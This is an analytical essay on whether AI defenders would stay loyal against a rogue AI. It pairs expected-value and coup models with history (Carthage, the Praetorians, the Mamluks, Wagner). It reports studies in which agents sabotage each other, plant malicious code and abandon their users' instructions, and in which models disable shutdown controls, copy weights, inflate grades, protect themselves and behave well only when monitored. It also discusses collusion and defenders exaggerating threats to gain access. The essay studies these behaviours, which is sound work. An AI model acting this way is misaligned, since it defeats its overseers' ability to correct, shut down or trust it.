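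Even good joint tests could not prove that defenders are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Independence is even harder to establish for AI defenders, because a shared hidden goal might cause no failures until the attack. If we think there is a 5% chance of such a goal, adding more defenders should not lower our estimate of the risk below 5%.

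## Would a misaligned defender still fight a rogue AI with different goals?

A misaligned defender whose goals differ from the rogue AI's may not want it to win, and might fight it as hard as a loyal defender would. In the expected-value model, k is the chance that a misaligned defender defects instead, and the worked case set it at 50%. Nobody can estimate k precisely, but it probably rises with the defender's power. A defender that could never gain control for itself has good reason to stay with people who can reward it, while one powerful enough to decide the war has more tempting options.

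This reasoning applies mainly to defenders with a hidden goal. A defender that works honestly until some situation triggers misbehavior doesn't compare offers from the two sides. Its k depends on whether an attack creates that situation and whether its operators can stop it in time.

### Why it might fight

Almost any large goal is easier to achieve with more computers, energy and factories, so two AI systems with different large goals are rivals even if neither is hostile to the other. A defender that helps the rogue win strengthens its own most dangerous competitor, and the rogue will need the defender less once people have lost.

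Future wars may have both people and AIs on each side, rather than all AIs against all people, just as human wars usually have many kinds of people on each side. Most people with incompatible goals live together peacefully because laws and contracts make it worthwhile. An AI that benefited from the same institutions might defend them even if it didn't share human values. But an AI would get little from them now, because it cannot own property or enforce a contract. Peter Salib, a law professor quoted in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, argues that an AI with no cooperative way to get what it wants has only uncooperative ones.

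Conspiracies are also fragile. The technology researcher Eric Drexler argued in 2022 that very capable AI systems would not inevitably collude, and that people could make collusion harder by using many different systems with separate tasks, little shared history and few chances to communicate. If a plot needs ten defenders to stay quiet, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, all ten will stay quiet only 35% of the time. If the ten are copies that all decide alike, the chance is 90%. Drexler's conditions are harder to maintain during an attack, because defenders have to share information quickly and anything they read on a captured machine could be a message from the rogue AI.

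A misaligned defender could defeat the rogue AI and then refuse to give up control, which also counts as defection. Rivalry between AIs makes an alliance less likely, but it gives the winner no reason to return control to humans. Suppose 30% of misaligned defenders would join the attacker or stand aside. The other 70% would fight, but a third of those would then keep power for themselves. In that case k is 53%.

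### Why it might come to terms with the rogue

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, expect AIs to collude once they are smart enough to matter. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths begin in warring factions, and the children reward informers from a chest of treasure, which works only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

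Yudkowsky and Soares add that the temptation would be greatest when AIs were about to help people solve alignment, because a misaligned AI might never get another chance at power. Victory over a rogue AI could create a similar temptation, because people would be frightened and determined to check every AI system they had, including the defenders.

War also harms the AIs. Suppose the rogue and the defender each have a 50% chance of winning a war for resources worth 100, and the war would destroy a fifth of them. Fighting would then give each AI 40 on average. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than 40, such as an equal split of 50 each. If people control the resources, the two AIs may do best by removing people first and dividing everything afterwards.

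The AIs may also find it easier to negotiate with each other than with people. They could exchange a thousand proposals before a government had discussed one, and settlements tend to disadvantage whoever is left out of the negotiations. Some kinds of collusion need very little negotiation, as Anthropic's price-fixing agents showed.

Historical rivals have both cooperated and fought. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, rival European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory without any African delegates. In North America, European powers fought one another for generations, and Native American nations' choice of allies among them mattered a good deal. But few of those nations ended up better off because of the colonisers' quarrels, which is a worrying precedent for people hoping to play one AI off against another.

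### Could two AIs make a binding agreement?

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon gave three explanations for why two sides might go to war even when splitting the proceeds would be better for both. Each side may hide its strength to get better terms, the two sides may be fighting over something they can't divide, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* applies these explanations to AI.

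Trust would be a serious problem for a defender considering an alliance with a rogue AI. The rogue might promise it half of everything, but once people had lost, the defender would no longer have their data centres or their help. If the rogue could then win a war against the defender nine times out of ten, it would have little reason to hand over half. A defender that foresaw this would want a guarantee in advance.

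People who expect AIs to collude have suggested several ways the AIs could guarantee that they would keep a deal. They might inspect each other's code, or jointly build a successor whose goals combine their own and give it all their resources. They might also reason so similarly that each could predict the other's choices.

Verifying a rival's goals, building a joint successor and predicting a rival from similar reasoning all require abilities that current models do not seem to have. A model's goals are not written in readable code, and human researchers can't yet reliably find them in its internal activity. An AI that could verify a rival's goals would have solved a large part of the alignment problem. Building a joint successor would require the same ability, because each side would have to check that the other had not cheated. Similar reasoning is most plausible between copies of one model,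 and would help a defender much less in predicting an unrelated rogue.

A defender also can't be sure the rogue is real. Developers often test models by putting them in invented situations, so a secret offer of alliance might come from the defender's own developer, and accepting it could get the defender shut down or retrained. This risk is a deterrent, but the same suspicion would make the defender doubt genuine offers from people.

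An agreement that neither side can enforce can still last long enough to do damage. Germany and the Soviet Union had no means of holding each other to their pact of August 1939, but both invaded Poland within weeks. By the time Germany broke the pact 22 months later, Poland had long been occupied. An AI alliance could likewise collapse only after it had removed people from power.

### A turf war between copies

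In its August 2026 study, Anthropic tested what AI agents do when their instructions conflict, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. Each run involved three copies of one Claude model, each on its own machine. All three had to convert the same Python program, stored on a fourth machine, but each into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic observed each run for four hours and did 120 runs for each model.

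With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging one another. They disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down one another's programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

Episodes ended in one of four ways: a truce, in which all three agents agreed on a resolution; a settlement by force, in which one agent locked the others out; a settlement by passivity, in which all but one gave up; or no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were never settled.

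Greater ability did not simply make the agents more peaceful. Mythos-class agents often locked out their rivals before reaching an agreement with them, and in some episodes they reversed a victory by force and then agreed to a truce. In many of the successful episodes, agents apologised in writing, removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to intervene.

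Several groups of Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves by holding tournaments to see which language performed best. In one tournament, the agent assigned Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the losing agents gave up the program, abandoning their users' instructions.

That tournament's result is the most troubling one for anyone relying on AI defenders, because the losers kept an agreement that nobody was enforcing, even though it hurt their own users. A defender that kept such an agreement with a rogue AI would have defected.

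But the experiment is weak evidence that a defender would do so. Anthropic assigned the agents' goals, and an AI may give up an assigned task much more readily than something it wants for its own sake. The agents were copies of one model, which probably helped them understand one another. An agent that lost the tournament lost only its task, whereas a defender that lost out in a deal with a rogue could lose everything. In many truces the agents also called in a human, which is closer to loyalty than to collusion, since people would want a defender with conflicting orders to stop and ask.

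The older models' behaviour is no more comforting. An agent that cannot stop fighting is unlikely to side with a rogue AI, but it may wreck the network it is supposed to protect.

### Would a defender refuse to shut down another AI?

A defender might also spare a rogue without any deal, because it objects to destroying another AI. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested eight models for this tendency, including models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers.

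*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes the scenarios, which were set in a fictional AI company. The model had to grade another AI's work or manage a server that held the other AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the model did the job properly, the other AI would be shut down. Nobody asked the model to prevent this, and it learned only how well the two had worked together.

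All eight models protected other AIs to some degree, by inflating grades, disabling shutdown controls, copying weights to another server, or following instructions only when they believed someone was monitoring them. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of an AI it had a good history with. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other AI's weights in up to 97% of trials. The models also protected uncooperative AIs, though less often.

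Most models also protected themselves more when another AI was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials on average with another AI present, compared with 1% when it was alone.

*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) reports that other models behaved differently. GPT 5.2 misreported results and tampered with controls at moderate rates but did not copy weights. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the other AI deserved an appeal. Dietrich points out that an open refusal at least lets the operator respond. A defender that refused during an attack would still be standing aside, but people would know they needed another one.

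Critics doubt that the results show loyalty between AIs. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports that some suspect the models recognised a simulation. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai suggests that they may be imitating the protective behaviour of the people whose writing they learned from. Potter replied that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome, not a motive. That is fair, and the outcome is what would matter in a war, but the motive affects whether AIs would also protect a rogue.

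The wording of the prompts could also matter. Kahn notes that Google DeepMind had traced much of the self-preservation in earlier experiments to prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Without such language, the behaviour nearly disappeared. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, said her team's prompts did not stress the model's goal. The team also found that a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, often copied another AI's weights when run in software that companies use for agents.

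A later replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, covered five of the models and confirmed that they protected other AIs more when past relations had been good. The rates of protection were less stable. Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team also got different results when it reran that model.

The replication also included a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four models tested this way protected the human about as much as they protected an AI. Fortune (2026) quotes the original researchers as suggesting that either a general aversion to harming other agents or something like "AI solidarity" could explain the behaviour. The result for human colleagues favours the first explanation.

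This is fairly good news for defence. A model that is reluctant to harm anybody should also care about the people a rogue is attacking, and the AIs in the experiments had only done poor work. The danger is that a rogue might convince the defender that the rogue is the victim. Dietrich proposes hiding the names of AI models from any AI that judges their work. This could reduce favouritism in an office, but it would help little in a war, where a defender would almost certainly notice that its opponent was an AI.

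### Can people make a better offer?

*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes promising a large reward to any misaligned AI that cooperates with people when it could instead have helped AIs take over. People would give the reward after the danger had passed, when they were much richer and could easily check which AIs had cooperated. An AI that admitted to being misaligned would receive something immediately, such as computing time in a secure environment.

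The proposal includes a formula for when an AI would accept. Let C be how much the defender values the payment from people, with 0 meaning that people win and pay it nothing. T is how much it values a victory by the rogue that brings it no payment, and R is the extra value of whatever the rogue would pay. If the defender defects, people still win with chance p. Its loyalty would raise that chance by Δ. It does better by staying loyal if

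pC > Δ(T − C) + (1 − p)R

The left side is the payment the defender would lose by defecting in cases where people win anyway. The first term on the right is what the defender gains by making a rogue victory more likely, which is negative if it prefers the payment to a rogue victory. The last term is the rogue's bribe, multiplied by the chance that the rogue survives to pay it.

Suppose people survive 90% of attacks if the defender is loyal and 25% if it defects, so p is 0.25 and Δ is 0.65. The defender does not care who wins (T = 0), and people offer it a payment worth 50. The rogue must then offer something worth more than 60 to win it over. If the defender thinks people are only 50% likely to keep their word, their offer is worth 25 to it, and the rogue can win it over with anything worth more than 30.

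Whether people can outbid a rogue AI for the defender's help therefore depends on whose promises the defender believes. According to the compensation proposal, deals are promising with an AI of roughly human ability that could not take power even with the help of every other existing AI. Such an AI can talk to people and study their record, but it knows nothing about the future AIs that might reward it. Deals are much less promising with an AI of greater than human ability that could take over by joining with another. Those two AIs can communicate, may understand each other's training, and have an obvious common interest in ending human control.

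Redwood Research likewise focuses on early AIs that have almost no chance of taking over. People have an advantage in bargaining with these AIs because more dangerous AIs don't exist yet and can't make offers. A rogue AI that is already attacking can make offers, so people lose that advantage.

Deals look more promising before an attack. People could pay a weak misaligned AI to demonstrate its misalignment, reveal security flaws or disclose the signals it would use to collude with other AIs. They could check much of this immediately. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* rates such purchases as the most promising and suggests prompt payments that people cannot take back. A promise not to seize power is harder to buy, because people may be unable to tell until much later whether the AI is keeping it. A defender's loyalty in a war is largely a promise of this kind.

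People's promises to AIs are also hard to believe. A technology company has no authority to give away part of humanity's future, and an AI knows that its developer can deceive it. Redwood Research suggests a foundation whose trustees would hold money on behalf of misaligned AIs, since AIs are not legal persons. *Being honest with AIs*, also from Redwood Research, proposes a publicly announced phrase that developers would use with a model only when they were telling it the truth. This would limit them, because many safety tests depend on fooling the model.

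There is little evidence so far that payment changes what AIs do. In an experiment described by Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus, an old model, a chance to object openly to tasks it disliked. They also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But offering money had no more effect than letting the model take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. Payment might also backfire, since an AI offered money for proof of its past scheming could scheme just to have proof to sell.

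Training could make modest offers more attractive to a misaligned AI. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to prefer, for example, a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. An AI that values resources by their square root would make this choice. It would also consider a guaranteed 1% of the world's resources as good as a 10% chance of controlling all of them. A misaligned AI of this sort might well accept a small guaranteed share rather than rebel.

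If people and a rogue AI both offer to pay a risk-averse defender, it will favour whichever side is more likely to be able to pay. This gives it a reason to stay loyal while people are clearly winning, but the rogue's offer becomes the safer one if they are losing. Promises of payment are therefore least reliable for keeping the defender loyal in the attacks where people most need its help.

### A range for k

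For defenders with hidden goals, a reasonable range for k is about 30% to 80%. This is a guess based on the arguments, since no experiment has tested such a defender against a real rogue AI.

The low end suits a defender that could not hold power by itself, has a credible offer from people, and faces a rogue it has no reason to trust. Putting k much lower would mean assuming that the defender would both fight the rogue and give up its position afterwards. The high end suits a defender that could take control alone or with the rogue's help. Even then, k is below 100% because the defender might misjudge its chances, suspect a test, or be satisfied with what people offer.

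If the defenders have at most a 50% chance of being misaligned, then even with a k of 80% they defect in at most 40% of attacks. That is just below the 44% limit above which people would do better to fight alone, given the survival chances in the worked case. But if the attack itself raised the chance of misalignment from 50% to 60%, any k above 74% would push the defection rate over that limit.

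## When have mercenaries, palace guards and foreign troops turned on their employers?

Rulers have long relied on armed people they could not fully trust, and their experience is the nearest thing to evidence about k from real wars. It gives some idea of when defenders defect, but not how often. Several famous betrayals came just after the fighting, when the employer needed the defenders less and tried to cut their pay or replace them. During the fighting, a dangerous enemy can discourage defenders from seizing power, though it may also tempt them to stand aside.

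### Carthage and its unpaid army

Carthage fought its wars mainly with hired soldiers. When it lost Sicily to Rome in 241 BC, it owed more than 20,000 of them back pay. Gesco, the commander who shipped them to Africa, saw the danger and sent them in small groups, so that Carthage could pay each group and send it home before the next one landed. But the government let them gather, because it was short of money and hoped they would accept less if it dealt with them all at once. Then it moved them to the town of Sicca and made them take their families and belongings, which it could have kept in Carthage as security.

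At Sicca the idle soldiers added up what Carthage owed them and arrived at an enormous sum. Hanno, the commander in Africa, asked them to settle for less than their agreed wages. They marched to Tunis, near Carthage, and camped there. The frightened government now offered to pay in full, but the soldiers also demanded the price of the horses they had lost, and then their overdue grain at the highest wartime price.

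Gesco came with the money and began paying it out, but two of the soldiers had reason to fear a settlement. Spendius was a runaway Roman slave, and Roman law allowed his master to have him tortured and killed. Mathos, a Libyan, had helped lead the protests. He told the other Libyans that once the foreigners had gone home, Carthage would take revenge on those who were left. The soldiers seized Gesco and the money. Later, when a Carthaginian general began pardoning prisoners, the rebel leaders had Gesco and the other captives, about 700 people in all, mutilated and killed so that their followers would go on hating Carthage.

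Carthage had taken half the crops of its Libyan subjects during the war with Rome, and about 70,000 Libyans joined the revolt. Carthage needed more than three years to defeat the rebels. It also lost Sardinia, where the mercenary garrison mutinied and the troops sent to suppress the mutiny joined it.

Most of the soldiers who rebelled against Carthage had fought for it against Rome to the end. They rebelled when they were no longer needed, and the quarrel over money became a war because their leaders did not believe they would be safe after laying down their arms. A misaligned AI defender could have a similar reason to rebel if it expected people to inspect and retrain it after a victory.

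Carthage had hired men of many nations because soldiers without a common language find it hard to conspire. But the mix of languages also made the mutiny almost impossible to calm. No general could speak to the whole army, and some officers told their men the opposite of what the general had said. People who rely on AI defenders from several developers may also find it harder to correct a false belief once it has spread among the AIs.

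### The guard that sold the throne

The Praetorian Guard protected the Roman emperor and was the main armed force in the capital. Pertinax, who became emperor in AD 193, promised each guardsman 12,000 sesterces. He paid, but he also stopped the guards from looting. After he had ruled for 87 days, 200 of them entered the palace with drawn swords and killed him.

Cassius Dio, a senator in Rome at the time, writes in his *Roman History* (translated 1927) that the doorkeepers let the soldiers in. Pertinax had cavalry and a night guard within call, but he went out to reason with the soldiers. They put their swords away, until one man attacked him and the others joined in.

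Two rich men then bid for the throne at the guards' camp. Sulpicianus, Pertinax's father-in-law, was inside, and Didius Julianus shouted his offers from the gate. The price reached 20,000 sesterces per guard before Julianus raised it to 25,000 and won. Herodian's *History of the Emperors* says instead that the guards advertised the sale from the walls and refused to let Sulpicianus in. Both historians say the guards took money for the throne and feared that Sulpicianus would avenge Pertinax.

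Septimius Severus, who governed a province on the Danube, soon marched on Rome with a much better army. He wrote to the guards, promising not to harm them if they kept the peace and gave up the men who had killed Pertinax. They did so, and the Senate had Julianus killed after a reign of 66 days. Severus executed the ringleaders, then dismissed the rest of the guards in disgrace and banished them from Italy.

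Within ten weeks, the same guards had killed one emperor, Pertinax, and abandoned another, Julianus. Pertinax had paid them what he promised, so money alone had not kept them loyal. Facing a dangerous enemy did not keep them loyal to Julianus either, because that enemy offered to spare them. They learned only after Julianus was dead that the offer was worth less than they had thought.

### The slave soldiers of Egypt

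Sultans of Egypt tried to ensure loyalty by raising their own soldiers, called Mamluks. They bought boys, mostly Turks from the steppes north of the Black Sea, converted them to Islam and trained them in barracks. Their teachers brought them up to regard the sultan as a father and one another as brothers, and the boys had no other family. After their training, the sultan freed them and gave them posts in the army or at court.

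In 1249 King Louis IX of France invaded Egypt and took the port of Damietta. Al-Makrisi reports in *Account of the Crusade of St. Louis* that the dying sultan, al-Salih Ayyub, had 50 officers strangled for abandoning the town, and that others then signalled to their commander that they were ready to kill the sultan. The commander refused because the sultan had only days to live and they could get rid of him whenever they liked. Al-Makrisi was born more than a century later, so the exchange may be invented.

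Al-Salih died that November. A Mamluk regiment beat the crusaders at Mansura in February 1250. Al-Salih's son Turanshah arrived after the battle and began giving the best posts to his own followers. The Egyptians captured Louis in April, and less than four weeks later, on 2 May, a group of Mamluk officers murdered Turanshah. According to *Memoirs of Louis IX, King of France*, the whole army watched and nobody defended him. The Mamluks then took control of Egypt, which their successors ruled until 1517.

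El-Merheb (2024), in *Louis IX and the transition from Ayyubid to Mamluk sultanate*, argues that the French king's captivity created the right circumstances for the Mamluks to commit the murder, and that the crusade let them present themselves as Egypt's protectors. Ten years later, they killed another sultan, this time one of their own. With a Mongol army in Syria, Sultan Qutuz made peace with his rival Baybars, and together they defeated the Mongols at Ain Jalut in September 1260. Baybars's faction killed Qutuz on the way home, and Baybars became sultan.

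### Wagner's march on Moscow

The Wagner Group was a private army that fought for Russia in Ukraine. The Russian state funded it, and the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin ran it. In May 2023, after months of heavy losses, Wagner captured the city of Bakhmut. Prigozhin had been accusing the defence ministry of denying his men ammunition. In June the ministry told all such groups to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended his independence.

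On 23 June Prigozhin claimed that the army had attacked his camps, and he set out to remove its leaders. By the next day his men held the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column had driven most of the way to Moscow. His men shot down several aircraft and killed the crews. Few soldiers on the ground joined them or tried to stop them. Prigozhin called off the march that evening under a deal negotiated by the president of Belarus. He died in a plane crash two months later.

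Wagner rebelled in the middle of a war, so having an undefeated enemy was not enough to keep it loyal. But the Russian defence ministry, unlike Ukraine, was about to destroy Wagner as an organisation. Regular soldiers let Wagner's column pass, which is also a warning that troops who would never start a mutiny may still wait to see who wins.

### The guards who stayed

The story of Vortigern is a famous account of betrayal by foreign troops, but it is weak evidence. Vortigern was supposedly a fifth-century British ruler who invited Saxon warriors to fight off raiders from the north. In the story, the Saxons complained about their supplies, then turned on the Britons and seized their land. The monk Gildas wrote the earliest surviving version perhaps a century later, in a work attacking the sins of the Britons, and later writers added much of the detail. Historians disagree about how much of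 it happened.

The Swiss Guards of Louis XVI are a well-documented case of loyalty. On 10 August 1792, revolutionaries attacked the Tuileries palace in Paris. The king had already fled to the legislature, and many of the French guardsmen at the palace went over to the attackers. About 900 Swiss stayed and fought until the king ordered them to stop. Around 600 of them died, many after surrendering. Their loyalty rested on commercial interest as well as personal honour. The Swiss cantons hired out regiments as a business, and customers would have stopped paying for troops who changed sides.

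People remember betrayals much more easily than quiet service. The Praetorian Guard existed for more than three centuries, and writers did not record the nights when it guarded the palace without incident. Gurkha soldiers from Nepal have served Britain since 1815, yet they are not a standard example in debates about foreign troops.

Statistics on coups correct this bias only partly. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count of 260 coups between 1919 and 2004, nearly 9% of all changes of leader. In dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, coups caused more than two-thirds of unconstitutional changes of leader. These figures show how leaders fell, but an estimate of k would also require the number of armies that could have overthrown their leaders and did not.

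### Machiavelli's argument

In *The Prince*, written in about 1513, Niccolò Machiavelli argued that mercenaries endanger a ruler whether or not their captain is skilled. A skilled captain will pursue his own greatness and may turn on his employer, while an unskilled one will lose the war. Machiavelli considered auxiliaries, troops borrowed from another ruler, even more dangerous because they arrive united and already obey someone else. He advised rulers to arm their own citizens.

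Machiavelli organised a citizen militia for Florence, but it broke before Spanish troops at Prato in 1512, and the republic he served fell soon afterwards. Loyal soldiers are not much better than disloyal mercenaries if they lose, and weak AI defenders have the same problem.

Political scientists now call the problem the guardianship dilemma. A force strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. McMahon and Slantchev built a mathematical model and found that arming against a worse enemy does not necessarily put a government in more danger from its own army, even though it makes that army stronger.

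### A general with two enemies

A general who overthrows the ruler still has to face the outside enemy. He enjoys power only if he beats the ruler's guards first and then the enemy.

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the ruler's guards have a strength of 1, the general's army a strength of m and the enemy a strength of T. An army of strength m beats an opponent of strength x with a chance of m/(m + x). Ruling is worth 1 to the general, and death or prison is worth 0. If he stays loyal and beats the enemy, he keeps a position worth b. A coup costs him c whether or not it succeeds. The values of his two options are therefore

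Loyalty: b × m/(m + T)

Rebellion: m/(m + 1) × m/(m + T) − c

Suppose m is 2, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. The army would beat the ruler's guards two times out of three. The table shows how the general's choice depends on the enemy.

| Enemy's strength (T) | Chance that the army beats the enemy | Value of loyalty | Value of rebellion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no enemy) | 100% | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.20 | 0.34 |
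| 5.3 | 27% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 20% | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The general rebels against a ruler whose enemy is weak and stays loyal once T passes about 5.3. The exact threshold is

T = (m/c) × [m/(m + 1) − (b + c)]

which here is 20 × (0.667 − 0.4). A strong enemy makes both options worse, but rebellion loses value faster. The general pays the full cost of a coup in any case, while the prize becomes less and less likely to last.

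The threshold rises with m, so a stronger army needs a stronger enemy to keep it loyal. If T is 8, the ruler can safely give the general an army of strength no more than 2.5, which has only a 24% chance of beating the enemy. An army of strength 10 would have a 56% chance, but its general would rebel. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that a ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can always avoid a coup, though sometimes only by fielding an army too weak for the war.

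Some evidence supports this. McMahon and Slantchev cite research that found coups are less common during wars and international crises. But they acknowledge other explanations. For example, an army at the front has fewer opportunities to seize the capital.

If the same reasoning applied to AI, misaligned defenders would be less likely to seize power during an attack than in quiet times. The worked case used the opposite assumption, with k at 50% and d at 20%. But the general in this model chooses only once, before he fights the enemy. If he stays loyal and wins, he is back in the first row of the table, with an army and no enemy, and rebellion is worth nearly twice as much as loyalty. Turanshah and Qutuz were both killed at that point. An AI defender might also wait for victory before seizing power, so k need not be low even if nobody attempts a coup during the attack.

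Mali is a harder case for the theory. In early 2012 its army was fighting a rebellion, and soldiers complained that the government was giving them too little to fight with. As Powell (2017) recounts, a mutiny turned into a coup that removed the president in March, and Islamist forces gained nearly half of the country in the crisis that followed. McMahon and Slantchev mention the coup to show that an enemy remains after a government falls. It does show that, but the enemy's presence did not stop the soldiers from rebelling. Their complaint also suggests that limiting an army's resources can give it a reason to rebel, a danger the formula leaves out. Similarly, OpenAI's agents in July broke out of restrictions that kept them from finishing their tasks.

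### When the army knows more than the ruler

McMahon and Slantchev ask why coups happen if rulers can always prevent them by limiting their armies. Their answer is that armies often know more about the enemy than rulers do.

In the example, a ruler who expects an enemy of strength 1 can give her general an army of strength 1 without provoking a coup. If the enemy turns out to have a strength of 8, that army has only an 11% chance of beating it. If she instead expects the strong enemy, she gives the general an army of strength 2.5. When the enemy is in fact weak and only the general knows it, rebellion is worth 0.41 to him and loyalty 0.21, so he rebels with the stronger army she gave him.

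People who depend on AI defenders would be in the ruler's position. Hugging Face already relied on a model to find out what its intruders had done, and in a larger attack people might know little about the rogue AI except what their defenders told them. A disloyal defender could exaggerate the threat to gain more access and then use it when it knew the danger was small. McMahon and Slantchev find that the dilemma weakens as the ruler's estimate of the threat approaches the army's. That is a reason to keep some way of judging an attack without the AI defenders, even if it is slower and cruder.

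### Standing aside

A general in this model either fights the ruler or fights for her. Paine (2022) objects in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that soldiers can also be disloyal by letting a rebellion or popular uprising win. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they may have little reason to save the ruler. He concludes that a competent army will stay loyal only when a radical movement threatens everyone in the regime's elite.

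The table shows that this objection is serious. At T = 8 the general does not rebel, but loyalty is worth only 0.06 to him because he will probably lose. If the enemy offers him a comfortable retirement worth 0.1, and he thinks there is a 70% chance that it will keep its word, standing aside is worth 0.07, more than loyalty. In this example, loyalty is never worth more than about 0.08 when the threat is strong enough to prevent a coup. The enemies that best deter a general from seizing power can therefore also win him over with the smallest bribes.

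Severus did almost exactly this with the Praetorians. If he had announced that he would kill every guardsman, they would have gained nothing by standing aside and might have fought. But soldiers who expect no mercy do not always fight. Powell points out that every standard measure of military strength in early 2014 would have put Iraq's army far ahead of Islamic State. That June, Iraqi soldiers abandoned Mosul to a much smaller force known for killing its prisoners. This does not refute Paine's claim, which is about competent armies, but it means that an enemy nobody can bargain with may make soldiers panic instead of keeping them loyal.

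Paine's argument is a reason to ask what a rogue AI would do with people's AI defenders if it won. If it would delete or retrain them, the defenders have good reason to fight. But a capable defender could be useful to the rogue, and storing a copy of one costs almost nothing, so the rogue would lose little by offering to spare it, and the offer would be fairly easy to believe. Some misaligned defenders might not care about surviving, and the rogue would have to offer them something else.

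### How rulers try to prevent coups

The simplest method is to have no army, as in Costa Rica, or a weak one. Muammar Qaddafi, who had taken power in Libya through a coup, deliberately kept his army weak. He could do this because he faced only moderate foreign threats for most of his 42 years in power. The equivalent for AI is to delegate little or nothing to AI defenders, which suits people who expect a weak attacker.

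Other rulers divide their forces. They create a second army or a militia to watch the first, spread units around the country, staff them with outsiders, or make commanders communicate only through the capital. McMahon and Slantchev report Powell's 2012 finding that parallel forces and extensive surveillance make coups rarer and less likely to succeed. But making it harder for commanders to coordinate a coup also makes it harder for them to coordinate in battle. Having AI systems from different developers watch one another applies the same method, and a shared misalignment weakens it just as a grievance shared by both armies would weaken the protection from a second army.

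Rulers also choose officers who benefit from the existing order. In South Africa under apartheid, the army kept combat roles for white soldiers. Saddam Hussein filled Iraq's security forces with Sunni Arabs like himself. In the model this raises b, which may have to be high to secure loyalty. For a general with an army of strength 10 to stay loyal when T is 8, his position would have to be worth 0.73, nearly three-quarters as much as ruling. Promising rewards to a misaligned AI is also an attempt to raise b, and a very capable defender might need a similarly large reward to stay loyal.

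McMahon and Slantchev argue that it makes no sense for rulers to deliberately appoint incompetent generals to protect themselves, as some scholars believe they do. A ruler can be just as safe with a brilliant general who has fewer troops, they say, and this saves money because talent is free. Applied to AI, their argument favours a very capable defender with tightly limited access over a weaker one with generous permissions. But it assumes that the general has only the troops the ruler gives him. A skilled defender might take more access than people gave it, as OpenAI's agents did.

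### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An AI defender that expects people to replace it after the war has much the same motive as the Mamluks had, though its means of acting on it could be very different.

A human conspirator has to recruit others, and anyone he approaches may report him. He also needs the units outside the plot to join it or stay out of the way. McMahon and Slantchev suggest that this may help explain why the huge armies of the Soviet Union and China stayed out of politics. Copies of one model provide much less of this protection, because they tend to make similar decisions. But copying also lets developers put a model through a hundred staged conspiracies to see what it would do, which no emperor could do with his guard commander. The model may realise that they are testing it, however.

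AI systems could also act much faster than human troops. Carthage had time to bargain with its soldiers, and even Wagner's mutiny lasted long enough for a foreign president to negotiate. People might discover an AI coup only after it had succeeded. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, loyalty depends on coups being costly, and a plot that is quick and easy to hide has a low cost. If that cost, c, falls from 0.1 to 0.01 in the example, the general stays loyal only when T exceeds 71. At that level his army has less than a 3% chance of beating the enemy, so his loyalty is of little use.

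Mercenaries want money, which an employer can withhold until the job is done, and many have families or property that the employer can threaten. Nobody knows what a misaligned AI would want, and it has no family. But an AI without goals of its own would not need a wage, so it would not have the grievance over pay that started Carthage's war with its mercenaries.

The greatest difference is that AI developers shape their defenders' characters from the beginning, to an extent that no employer of mercenaries could, and this gives them a real advantage. The Mamluks are the closest historical parallel. Their training produced excellent soldiers, but historians disagree about how loyal they were even to al-Salih, who had bought and promoted them, and whatever loyalty they felt towards him did not extend to his son. Developers may also make a model loyal without knowing exactly what it is loyal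 to. It might be the company, whoever is giving the instructions, or some habit that training happened to reward. These loyalties could all look the same until a government takes over a company's model in an emergency and gives it orders the company would not have given.

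## How much more harm can a defender with privileged access do than an outsider?

Privileged access means permissions that an outsider lacks, such as administrator rights, secrets or control of safeguards. Most defenders need some of it to do their job, and it is the main reason defection does so much harm. The ratio of insider to outsider harm isn't fixed, but a single insider can easily do more harm than thousands of outsiders. The harm depends on how much the insider can reach and how long people take to notice, and surprisingly little on how clever the insider is.

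### Why access multiplies harm

An outsider has to get through the defences and find what is valuable, and may set off an alarm at any step. An insider starts behind the defences, like the guards who walked into Pertinax's palace, and already knows where the valuable things are. An insider who works in security may also be able to switch off the alarm, or may be the person who responds to it. People usually look for an outside culprit first, which gives the insider more time.

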